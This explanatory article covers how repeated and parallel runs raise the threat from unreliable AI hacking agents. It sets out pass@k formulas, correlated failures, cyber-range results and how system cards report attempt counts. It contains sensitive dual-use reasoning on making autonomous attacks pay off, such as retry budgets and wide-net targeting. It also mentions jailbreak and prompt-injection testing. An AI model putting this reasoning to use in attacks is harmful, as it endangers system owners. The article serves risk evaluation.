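# Repeated and parallel attempts by unreliable AI hacking agents

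## Why does a hacking agent that usually fails still matter?

A hacking agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a network scanner, that chooses and carries out the steps of a computer attack by itself. Security companies use these agents to look for weaknesses in their clients' systems, and criminals and states can use them to break in. Many agents are unreliable. An agent given the same task ten times may succeed twice, once or never. But it is easy to run again, so an attacker can restart it after a failure, run fifty copies at the same time, or try it on a thousand systems to find any it can break into. The danger therefore depends on how often the agent succeeds, what each attempt costs, and what happens at the target when an attempt fails.

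### What happens in one run

An agent works in a loop, which *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes for agents of every kind. A surrounding program gives the model the goal, the history so far and a list of tools. The model writes text, the program reads that text as an action and carries it out, and the result goes into the history before the model writes again. For a hacking agent, the action might be a command that lists the services running on a machine, and the result is whatever the machine sends back.

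A run, or attempt, is one try at a task or target. It ends when the agent reaches the goal or hits a limit the operator set beforehand, such as a cap on the number of rounds or on how much text the model may read and write. The per-run success rate, p, is the share of runs on a given task or target that reach the goal.

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, describe the procedure as two nested loops. The inner loop is a single run of up to N rounds. The outer loop clears the agent's memory and starts a new run, up to k times, stopping at the first success. Raising N gives an agent more time to correct itself, but Wei and colleagues note that agents sometimes get stuck repeating the same command. Extra rounds do little to fix this, whereas a new run at least starts without the bad idea in memory.

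Researchers mostly measure p in two artificial settings. The first is the capture-the-flag task, which is borrowed from human security competitions and tests one or a few skills. The agent gets a description and usually some files, and must exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden string, the "flag". The second is the cyber range, a simulated network on which the agent must chain many steps together. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, built a range called The Last Ones, which has 32 steps and about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to complete.

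In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish that range, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Each model faced the same network in every attempt.

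The strongest models have since become much more reliable. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes a harder range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models in the title solved it in every completed run, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the caveats: the model's cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a set-up error gave the model a head start. An attacker with such a model and such a target has little need to retry. Weaker models are still usually unreliable, including those anyone can download and run privately. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, the best of these at the time, typically stalled around step 11 of The Last Ones.

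### Why two runs end differently

Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, ran four older or smaller models 100 times each against one deliberately vulnerable server, with the same instructions every time. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite broke into all three of the server's services in 85 runs, Claude Sonnet 4 in 61, GPT-4o-mini in 56 and qwen2.5-coder:14b in 25. (Errors at Anthropic's end cut short the other 39 Claude runs, so 61 probably undersells that model.)

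Most of this variation starts with how a language model produces text, which it does in small pieces called tokens. For each piece, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software usually draws one at random in proportion to those probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal give a toy example of a customer-service agent whose next action is to look up the order with probability 64%, escalate the case with 20%, ask a question with 14% and refuse with 2%. In more than a third of runs, the agent will therefore do something other than look up the order, and from then on the model's input will contain a different history. Erdem's hacking agents varied in the same way. GPT-4o-mini attacked the file server first in 82 of its 100 runs.

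In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents, which work in the same kind of loop as hacking agents. They found that two runs on the same task typically diverge within the first 1% of their length. In one pair, the first 93 tokens were identical, and the runs differed at the 94th, with "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. The run that wrote "Let me search" went on to look inside a single file, put its fix in the wrong place and failed, while the other searched a whole directory and solved the task.

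That pair came from a test with random sampling turned off. Tiny rounding differences, which depend on the hardware and on which other requests the computer is handling, can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. For one of the models, turning sampling off moved the typical first difference from the 5th token to the 56th, which is still very near the start.

An agent is very unlikely to repeat a long run exactly. *Agentic Security* (2026), a study of automated security testing, treats each sampled decision as a biased coin flip. If each decision has at most a probability κ of coming out the same way twice, two runs of L decisions match throughout with a probability of at most κ^L. With κ at 99% and 300 decisions, the probability is at most about 5%.

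Different paths can lead to the same result, so an attacker cares about how often the outcome changes. *MobileCybench* (2026), which tests whether agents can build working attacks on mobile apps, gave each combination of agent and task two independent attempts. Both attempts worked in 47 combinations, and only one worked in 30. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) ran one system twice on the same 100 known flaws in Linux, asking it to write a program that triggers each flaw. The totals were close, with 56 successes and then 52, but the system succeeded on 11 flaws only the first time and 7 only the second. It succeeded on 45 both times and failed on 37 both times.

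The agent failed twice on each of those last 37 flaws, but two runs are too few to tell which ones it would exploit by the tenth try and which it never would. Repetition helps only with the first kind. *From Controlled to the Wild* (Conde, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) points out that repeated runs can also uncover additional weaknesses in the same target, because different runs use tools in different orders and reach different states.

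### One success can be enough

Suppose an agent breaks into a certain kind of system in only 1% of runs. *When Success Rates Mislead*, by Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, calculates how much an attacker who keeps trying would spend on average to get in, which it calls the expected cost per success. If each run costs $1, the expected cost is $100, which many criminals can afford.

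An old observation about computer security is that an attacker can keep trying and may need only one success, while the defender has to stop every attempt. More attempts therefore make the defender's job harder, even if the attacks get no better. A company that stops 99 of every 100 attempts suffers one break-in a year if it faces 100 attempts a year, and ten if it faces 1,000. To get back to one, it would have to stop 999 of every 1,000.

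*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) accepts that one success can be enough for an attacker, but with qualifications. Within any one campaign, the attacker must get past the full set of defences, so a defender who catches one step may stop the rest. Failures do the attacker little harm only as long as they don't reveal the attacker's methods. An attacker with a deadline, such as the end of a crisis, can lose just by being delayed. An attacker who wants to stay inside a network may have to succeed many times, because the defenders keep throwing the intruder out. The claim that one success is enough therefore fits the theft of a customer database much better than it fits years of spying.

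### Three ways to repeat

The simplest way is to run the agent repeatedly on one target. The attacker waits for each run to end and starts another only if it failed, so they spend nothing on runs after the first success. Later runs can also benefit from earlier ones. For example, Wei and colleagues had their model rewrite its own instructions after each failure. However, running attempts one after another is slow. Thesis9 reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours 18 minutes, and twenty runs of that length in sequence would take more than four days.

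Running attempts on one target in parallel saves the attacker from waiting for each to finish before starting the next. Twenty copies finish in about the time the slowest one takes. But once one succeeds, the attacker has paid for work by the other nineteen that is no longer needed, and the copies cannot learn from each other's failures unless someone connects them. If the target is a live system, all twenty also attack it at the same time.

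The attacker can instead spread the runs over many targets, with one or a few on each. More targets mean more chances to succeed, but the chances are not equal. The probability of success, p, depends on both the agent and the system it attacks, so it may be high against a neglected server and zero against the well-maintained one next to it.

### What a failed attempt leaves behind

A failed run can hurt the agent's chances on the next one, depending on the target. In a resettable environment, the attacker can restore or copy the target so that every run starts from the same point. For example, if the attacker copies a program to their own machine, the agent can crash it repeatedly and still start each run with the program intact. A non-resettable environment keeps the effects of earlier attempts. For example, a login page may lock an account after several wrong passwords, which makes the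 next run harder. Wei and colleagues call these two kinds of environment "non-stateful" and "stateful", and allow only a single run in a stateful one.

That is probably too strict a description of live systems. Irregular observes that a failed attack on a computer, unlike a failed burglary, can leave the target unchanged and the way in still open. A server that nobody monitors may be close to resettable in practice. An attack can also combine both sorts of attempt. For example, the agent might search for a flaw in a private copy of some software and touch the live system only at the end.

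The usefulness of an unreliable agent also depends on the attacker's aim. In a wide-net attack, any few successes will do. Someone who wants stolen card numbers may try 10,000 small online shops and get into ten, without caring which ten. In a single-target attack, only the chosen target counts, such as the payment records of one particular bank. Irregular's case for looking at cost rather than success rates is mainly about wide-net attacks. Irregular grants that when a skilled group goes after one closely watched system, a failed attempt can alert the defenders, close the path for good, or bring legal and political trouble, so the group needs a high chance of success within very few tries.

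Attacking many targets also avoids the problem that a failed attempt can affect later attempts on the same target. The shops are live systems that an attacker can't reset, but after failing at one, the attacker can move on to another they haven't tried.

### What the argument takes for granted

The case for worrying about an agent that usually fails rests on four conditions.

- Runs are cheap compared with what a success is worth. At the prices AISI gives, one long run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with the much weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro.
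- Failure leaves the way open, either because the same target can take another attempt or because there is another target to try.
- The attacker can recognise success. A flag settles the matter at once, and so does access to data that should have been out of reach. A hundred reports from an agent that says it has broken in, ninety-nine of them wrong, are worth a good deal less.
- Weak targets remain. A rate of 1% against an unpatched machine may be a rate of zero against a patched one, and no number of runs changes that.

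## How much does repetition raise the chance of success?

Suppose an agent has a per-run success rate p against one target in a resettable environment. One run fails with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't change the odds of the next, two runs both fail with probability (1 − p)², and k runs all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success in k runs, which researchers call pass@k, is what remains:

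pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Solving for k gives the number of runs needed to reach a chosen chance of success q: k = ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

The average number of runs needed to get the first success is 1/p. The first run always happens. The second happens only if the first fails, which has probability 1 − p, the third only if the first two fail, which has probability (1 − p)², and so on. Adding these probabilities gives the average number of runs, 1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … = 1/p.

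| Per-run success rate | Runs for a 50% chance | Runs for a 95% chance | Average runs to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 299 | 100 |
| 5% | 14 | 59 | 20 |
| 10% | 7 | 29 | 10 |
| 30% | 2 | 9 | 3.3 |

At low success rates p, the two middle columns are close to 0.7/p and 3/p, so an agent that is half as reliable needs about twice as many runs. Making the average number of runs in the last column does not guarantee a success. At a 1% success rate, an attacker who stops after 100 runs still has a 37% chance that every run failed.

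The 10% row roughly describes Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI that anyone can download. It completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open Weight AI Model Kimi K3 Completes Simulated Network Attack*. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate, but if the rate really is 10%, someone who ran the model 29 times against that network would very probably succeed at least once.

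### One run at each of many targets

The natural measure for a wide-net attack is the expected number of successes, which is the sum of the success rates on the individual targets, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ. An attack on 1,000 targets has ten expected successes if the success rate is 1% on every target, or if it is 0.1% on 900 of them and 9.1% on the other 100.

A thousand runs that each have a 1% chance of success produce ten successes on average, whether or not the runs are independent. Independence affects how far the actual number is likely to stray from ten. If the runs are independent, the chance of no success at all is about 0.004%. But suppose all thousand targets run the same software, and there is a 1% chance that the agent's model can exploit it. The expected number is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that every run fails and a 1% chance that every run succeeds. A defender who plans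 only for the expected number would overlook the possibility that all thousand targets are compromised.

### Why an average success rate misleads

The formula for repeated runs uses the success rate on the particular target. Published success rates are usually averages over many tasks, and using one in the formula can give a badly wrong answer.

If an agent succeeds in 20% of runs on half of all tasks and never succeeds on the other half, its average success rate is 10%. For that rate, the formula gives a 65% chance of at least one success in ten runs. But the actual chance is 89% on the first half of the tasks and zero on the rest, which makes it 45% for a randomly chosen task. After a hundred runs, the formula gives almost 100%, while the true figure is 50%.

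The 65% figure for at least one success is correct if each of the ten runs goes to a new task drawn at random from the same mix, because each run then has an independent 10% chance. Uneven difficulty therefore lowers the chance of success much more for an attacker who keeps trying one target than for one who tries a new target each time.

Real targets seem to vary widely in difficulty. If all 100 Linux flaws in *Patch-to-PoC* had been equally hard, one of the system's two passes should have succeeded and the other failed on about 50 of them, but this happened on only 18. Most flaws were either fairly easy for that system or very hard.

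Each failure thus makes it more likely that the task is one of the impossible ones. In the half-and-half example, the chance that the next run will succeed falls from 10% at the start to 8.9% after one failure, 4.9% after five and 1.9% after ten, even though the agent hasn't got any worse.

### Shared failures

Two runs of the same model can be statistically independent and still fail for the same reason. Each run makes its own random choices, so once the model, the instructions and the target are fixed, the runs behave like tosses of the same coin. But the chance of success may be very low, and it is the same for every run.

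*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured both effects by asking small models for rough numerical estimates. After subtracting the average error for the question and the batch, the researchers found almost no correlation between repeated answers from one model (−0.01 to 0.03). But all the answers to a question shared its average error, and drawing more answers did not remove it. Some batches used a different version of the prompt, and answers within each of those batches shared an additional error, which raised the correlation to as much as 0.65 for one model.

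An error shared by every copy of a hacking agent lowers p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, on a particular target. If the model lacks information about the obscure file format that contains the flaw, fifty parallel copies will lack it too. If the instructions point the agent to the wrong server, every copy starts there.

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote of the outputs, in the hope that the teams will make different mistakes. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea with 27 programmers at two universities and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment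 with 48 programs written by five agent systems. Out of a million test inputs, 429 caused two or more programs to fail, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. The task called for the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger.

Switching models helps an attacker avoid shared failures, but the evidence on how much is mixed. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among three programs achieved only 43% of the gain in reliability that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when all the programs came from one model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a Google model and one from the company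 Writer, with no publicly stated link between them, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the test questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to agree more in their errors. By contrast, *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) gave several models a long puzzle and found that they failed at largely different steps.

The voting results exaggerate the attacker's problem, because a vote needs most of the copies to be right, while an attacker who can recognise a success needs only one. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, 27 of the 48 programs never failed, so someone able to pick out the correct output would have had one for every input. This attacker fails when every available model has a success rate close to zero on the target.

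### The curve that researchers observe

The best-known measurements of repeated attempts come from Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*. They drew up to 10,000 answers per problem from the models of the time, mostly on mathematics and programming, and tracked coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer. For most models and tasks, coverage after k attempts roughly followed

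coverage ≈ exp(a·k^b)

with a and b both negative. Because b is negative, k^b shrinks as k grows. The product a·k^b is then a negative number that climbs towards zero, and coverage climbs towards 100%. At k = 1 coverage is e^a, so a sets the starting point. The closer b is to zero, the more slowly repetition helps.

In one of their examples, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct repaired 15.9% of the real software faults in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt each, 29.6% with five and 56% with 250. These scores are out of date, but they show how inaccurate the simple formula can be. With p at 15.9%, it predicts 58% after five attempts and practically 100% after 250. A curve of the form above, fitted to the results for one and 250 attempts, has a ≈ −1.84 and b ≈ −0.21. It predicts 27% after five attempts, close to the measured 29.6%, and implies that another 250 attempts on every fault would add less than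 five percentage points.

If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts should be 1 − (1 − p)^k, so the failure rate should fall exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found this pattern for individual problems in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* The average failure rate falls much more slowly because it combines problems of very different difficulty.

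If the tasks' success rates p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance that all k runs fail is the integral of (1 − p)^k from 0 to 1, which is 1/(k + 1). It therefore takes 9 runs to bring the unsolved share down to 10%, and 99 to bring it down to 1%. For a single task with p = 50%, the chance that every run fails drops below 10% after four runs and below 1% after seven. Progress is slower in the mixed set because the easy tasks tend to be solved first, so the remaining tasks are increasingly hard.

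Schaeffer and colleagues proved more generally that a power law appears if, and under mild conditions only if, the number of tasks with success rates near zero also follows a power law. This explains an exception in an earlier study of jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards), where repeated attempts on Llama 3 8B Instruct succeeded faster than any power law. Attackers could break the model on every prompt within the number of tries allowed, so no near-impossible prompts remained to slow the average down.

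Papers write the coverage curve with different signs, which matters when comparing them. Schaeffer and colleagues write it as −log(coverage) ≈ a·k^(−b), with a and b positive. Wei and colleagues, who apply it to hacking agents, write coverage as exp(a·k^(−b)) and say that a and b are typically both negative. With those signs, coverage would fall towards zero with more attempts, but their measured coverage rises, so b has to be positive in that form.

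Extending the curve beyond the data is also risky, because it always approaches 100%, which assumes that every task would eventually be solved. Brown and colleagues point out that this is true in principle of any model that gives every possible text some probability. In practice, a success rate of one in a trillion is effectively zero. In their tests, no model in the Pythia family of small models solved any of the contest programming problems, even with 10,000 tries at each.

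### Persist or move on

The estimate of 1/p runs per success can also be wrong when targets differ in difficulty. Suppose half of a large set of targets have p = 20% and the other half have p = 0.1%. The average rate is just over 10%, so an attacker who makes one run against each target will succeed about once every ten runs, which matches the estimate. An attacker who stays with each target until a run succeeds will need an average of 5 runs for the easier targets and 1,000 for the harder ones, or about 500 per success overall.

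In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) analyzed the general case of language models solving sets of problems. If the power law's exponent is below 1 in magnitude, as it commonly is, the average number of attempts needed to solve a randomly chosen problem is infinite, because the very hard problems dominate the average. They proved that when nobody knows the difficulties in advance and attempts are independent, trying each unsolved problem once per round solves the most problems for a given number of attempts. In a finite set, each round yields fewer solutions than the last because the easy problems are solved first.

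This result helps only wide-net attackers. In a single-target attack, the attacker is left with whatever p that target happens to have.

When the total budget is fixed, more runs mean shorter runs. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) compared one long run with ten runs that shared the same total token budget, the amount of text a model may read and write. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, splitting the budget raised the average success rate of six models only from 65.7% to 72.0%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions answered without tools, the rate rose from 41.7% to 60.6%. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget, and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse on TerminalBench with ten short runs than with one long run. The comparison did not include hacking tasks, but those resemble TerminalBench more than an exam,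 because an agent has to complete a series of steps before it produces a result.

### Repeating a whole run or a single step

Each step of an attack on a network depends on the ones before it. If an attack has 32 steps, like The Last Ones, and the agent has a 90% chance of getting each one right, a whole run succeeds with probability 0.9^32, or 3.4%. The chance that at least one of three runs succeeds is only 10%.

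If the agent can try each step up to three times, a step fails only if all three tries fail, which has probability 0.1³, or 0.1%. The chance of finishing the 32-step chain is then 0.999^32, about 97%. An attacker who instead restarted the chain after every failed step would need up to 99 runs to have the same chance of success.

Small improvements in the success rate of each step can also greatly raise the chance of success. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gives the probability of completing H steps as r^H, assuming a constant step success rate r and no corrections. The number of steps an agent can reliably complete therefore grows very quickly as r approaches 100%. Raising r from 90% to 99% increases the chance of completing a 32-step chain from 3.4% to 72%.

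Agents already retry steps within a run, and a larger token budget lets them retry more. In the AI Security Institute's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. A model's measured success rate on a whole range therefore already includes a good deal of step-level retrying, and applying the jump from 3.4% to 97% to that rate would count those retries twice.

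The 97% also depends on assumptions that often don't hold in real attacks. One is that all the steps are equally hard. If 31 steps each succeed 99% of the time and one succeeds only 5% of the time, a whole run succeeds 3.7% of the time, almost the same as before. But three tries per step raise that to only 14%, because the hard step alone needs 59 tries for a 95% chance of success.

The cyber ranges show signs of such hard steps. AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps over its first ten attempts at The Last Ones, so the seven unfinished runs must have averaged about 18. They would have averaged about 12 if every step had been equally likely to end the run. Ten runs are too few to prove much, but GLM-5.2's tendency to stall around step 11 also suggests that some steps are harder than others.

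In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), a system solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs. It took several answers from a model at every step, chose between them by vote, and completed more than a million steps without a mistake. Pushkin and Abbé found that the puzzle's steps are about equally easy for a model. They then tried step-by-step voting on Checkers Jumping, where a few steps had error rates above 50%. More votes did not help there because the model kept choosing the same wrong move. With a reliable check on each move, retrying would still have worked wherever the model was sometimes right.

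Retrying individual steps also requires the agent to keep its earlier progress. If it obtains a working password at step 10, that password must still work after two failed tries at step 11. If the defenders reset the password or rebuild the machine, the agent loses its progress on earlier steps as well as the current one.

Finally, the agent must notice that a step has failed, and the failure must do no harm. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how agents break this condition: repeated small errors can use up the budget, corrupt the state of the system or set off side effects before the agent detects the problem. A hacking agent might crash the service it was trying to exploit, or carry on for hours with a false belief about which machine it controls. Even a modest share of such failures matters a great deal over 32 steps. With a 90% success rate and up to three tries per step,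 the chance of finishing depends on how many failures end the run:

| Share of failed tries that end the run | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| 1 in 10 | 69% |
| 1 in 2 | 18% |
| All | 3.4% |

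## How does pass@k shape claims about what a model can do?

The formulas for repeated runs assume a known success rate, but an evaluator has only a count of successes from a limited number of runs. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) devised the usual way to estimate pass@k from such a count. They tested Codex, an early OpenAI code-writing model, on 164 programming problems. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100 attempts each.

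Earlier researchers had made exactly k attempts at each problem and checked whether any succeeded, which gives noisy results. Chen and colleagues instead made 200 attempts at each problem and worked out how often a random selection of k of them would include a success. If c of n attempts succeeded, there are C(n, k) ways to choose k attempts, and C(n − c, k) of those choices contain only failures. The estimate for one problem is therefore

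pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

and the model's score is the average over all problems.

Suppose a hacking agent succeeds in 2 of 12 runs and an evaluator wants pass@5. There are 792 ways to choose five runs from 12, and 252 of them include neither success, so the estimate is 1 − 252/792, or 68%. Putting the measured rate of 2/12 into the simple formula gives 1 − (10/12)^5, or 60%.

The simple formula gives each of the five runs a 2/12 chance of success. The estimator draws runs without putting them back, so each failure drawn leaves a higher share of successes among the rest. The estimator's higher figure is right on average, while the simple formula's is too low because errors in the measured success rate don't cancel out. Suppose a task has a true success rate of 50%, so pass@2 is 75%, and an evaluator makes just two runs. Both methods give 0% if the two runs fail and 100% if they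 both succeed. Half of the time exactly one run succeeds, and the simple formula gives 75% while the estimator gives 100%. Over many such experiments, the simple formula averages 62.5% and the estimator averages the correct 75%.

In a single experiment, 68% may still be further from the true value than 60%. The estimator also requires at least k runs, and if none of them succeeded, it gives 0% for every k.

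### Different headlines from the same runs

Imagine that an agent makes ten runs at each of five tasks and succeeds 10, 6, 2, 1 and 0 times. Suppose also that the best of its ten passes through the whole set solved three tasks. An evaluator could truthfully publish any of these scores:

| Headline | What it counts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| pass^5 | Chance that all of five runs at a task succeed | 20% |
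| Average success (pass@1) | 19 successes in 50 runs | 38% |
| Best single run | Three of five tasks on the best pass | 60% |
| pass@5 | Chance that at least one of five runs at a task succeeds | 66% |
| Solved at least once | Four of five tasks | 80% |

The average success rate is the relevant figure for an attacker who makes one run at each of many targets. If the targets resemble these tasks, the attacker will compromise about 38 of every 100.

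For an attack on a single target, the relevant measure is pass@k for that target, with k set to the number of tries the target allows. The average over other tasks hardly matters. If the target resembles the third task, where two of ten runs succeeded, the chance of success is 20% with one try and 78% with five.

A defender buying a tool to test their own systems usually wants pass^k, the probability that all k runs succeed. If the tool finds a flaw in only two of ten runs, a clean report from one run is weak evidence that the flaw is absent. The buyer could run the tool five times on each new software version, which would make pass@5 the right measure again, but that costs five times as much and produces five sets of reports to check.

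"Solved at least once" and the best single run show whether a model can do something at all. Both can rise but never fall as the evaluator adds runs, so they are unsuitable for comparing models that had different numbers of runs.

For one task with success rate p, pass^k is p^k. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a pass^5 of 59% and a pass@5 of 99.999%. The two measures are close only when an agent nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model solved the Zero Energy range in all 12 runs, so both measures give it the same score on that network.

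### How many attempts evaluators count

Published scores are hard to compare because k varies widely. The table combines a list by Wei and colleagues with values from Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which merges about fifteen hacking tests into one index.

| Test or report | k | Listed by |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, professional-level capture-the-flag tasks (original study) | 3 | Wei and colleagues |
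| Cybench (public leaderboard) | 1 | Epoch AI |
| NYU CTF, tasks from a university competition | 5 | Wei and colleagues |
| UK and US government institutes on OpenAI's o1 | 10 | Wei and colleagues |
| OpenAI on o3, capture-the-flag tasks | 12 | Wei and colleagues |
| Anthropic on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30 | Wei and colleagues |
| Anthropic's SCONE-Bench, flaws in blockchain programs | 8 | Epoch AI |
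| OpenAI's internal cyber ranges | 16 | Epoch AI |

Even pass@k scores with the same k can measure different things. OpenAI ran each capture-the-flag task 16 times and, as quoted by Epoch AI, recorded pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts". If an agent succeeded in one of the 16 runs, Chen and colleagues' estimator would give a pass@12 of 75%. But if "best set" means the 12 most successful runs, that set would always include the one success, so the score would be 100%, the same as pass@16.

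News reports often leave out k. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) gave capture-the-flag scores of 27% for GPT-5 and 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max without giving the number of attempts. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's capture-the-flag test as pass@12. A model with a pass@12 of 76% may succeed in 11% of its runs, if all the tasks are equally hard for it, or in 76% of them, if it always solves some tasks and never solves the others.

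Two older studies show how the choice of k affects comparisons between agents and between tasks. In *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2026) tested HPTSA, a system in which a planning agent sends specialist agents to attack a website. They built it on GPT-4 and tried it on 14 real flaws without describing the flaws to it. Its pass@1 was 18% and its pass@5 was 42%. If attempts were independent and every flaw were equally hard, pass@5 would have been 63%, so some flaws were much harder than others. Zhu and colleagues made pass@5 their main measure because one successful attempt is enough to compromise a system.

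HPTSA did 4.3 times as well as a single GPT-4 agent on pass@1 but only twice as well on pass@5, because repeated attempts helped the weaker agent proportionally more. Someone trying to show that a new design is an improvement would prefer the pass@1 comparison, but pass@5 is more useful for judging the threat from attackers with simple tools.

In *BountyBench*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) gave agents up to three attempts at each of three jobs, using 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The best agents found a flaw in 12.5% of cases, exploited a flaw they had been told about in 67.5%, and repaired one in 90%. Counting a job as done if any of the three attempts succeeds makes sense for an attack. For repairs, it assumes that the defender can identify a working patch before deploying it, as the researchers could with their automatic checks.

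### What recent system cards report

AI companies publish a "system card", a report on a model's abilities and risks, with most major releases. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported results on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Each flaw has 16 levels of progress, the last of which is the ability to run any code the attacker chooses.

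OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's score as 100%. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model had five attempts at each flaw and got full credit if any one reached the final level. An agent that succeeded in only one of its five attempts at each flaw would also score 100%.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports average progress of 11.80 levels out of 16 (74%) per attempt and complete success in 222 of 410 runs (54%). The model attempted each of the 41 flaws ten times, including five runs with automatic prompts to keep going whenever it stopped early. The 222 successes must therefore cover at least 23 flaws and could cover all 41. This means Mythos 5.1 solved between 56% and 100% of the flaws at least once, and the published totals don't show whether Astra is better on this test.

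Contamination may also have raised Astra's score, since the model could have learned about these old flaws in training. OpenAI built a second version of the test from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. On that version, noze's *GPT-6 Astra* lists scores of 39.0% for Astra and 11.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI does report two values of k for SRE-Bench, a set of 262 challenges in working out how a program functions without its source code. Astra solved 88.0% with one attempt and 99.2% with four, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. If every challenge had been equally hard for Sol, it would have solved 96% with four attempts, but it failed all four attempts on nearly a third of the challenges. Switching to Astra, the newer model, would probably help much more than giving Sol more attempts.

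Irregular tested Astra for OpenAI on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long attack scenarios. Astra solved nine of them at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. Epoch AI lists other models' average rates on the same test, which are comparable to Astra's 59% rather than its nine out of ten. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 averaged 36.7%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, an earlier model, averaged 0%.

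In Anthropic's Firefox test, the average success rate shows how consistently one model could exploit each kind of crash, but not how consistently another could. Each model made five attempts at each of 50 kinds of crash in an old version of the browser's JavaScript engine, without the browser's other defences. Mythos 5.1 built a full exploit in 245 of 250 attempts. Its five failures involved at most five kinds of crash, so it succeeded every time on at least 45. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 131 attempts. It could have exploited 27 kinds nearly every time and the rest never, or all 50 about half the time. Retrying would gain an attacker almost nothing in the first case but a great deal in the second.

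In OpenAI's jailbreak test, an attacker gets n tries at obtaining harmful help, and the model passes only if it resists every one. The model's pass rate is therefore the defender's pass^n, which equals one minus the attacker's pass@n. For prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads, OpenAI instead reports that an average of 99.79% of attacks were resisted. If every attack had the same independent chance of working, a model with that average would have a 12% chance of resisting 1,000 in a row.

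### How safety frameworks treat a rare success

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, sets a "Critical" level for hacking ability. A model reaches this level if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. The definition doesn't specify a success rate or a number of attempts.

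OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level, partly because of two expert-supervised tests on real software. In one, the model took 29 hours to develop a working attack on a browser build that turned out to lack some protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In the other, it broke into a hardened operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI describes one successful attack on each target and gives no failure rate. Before the model's release, OpenAI had applied an even more cautious standard, announcing that it could not rule out Critical abilities.

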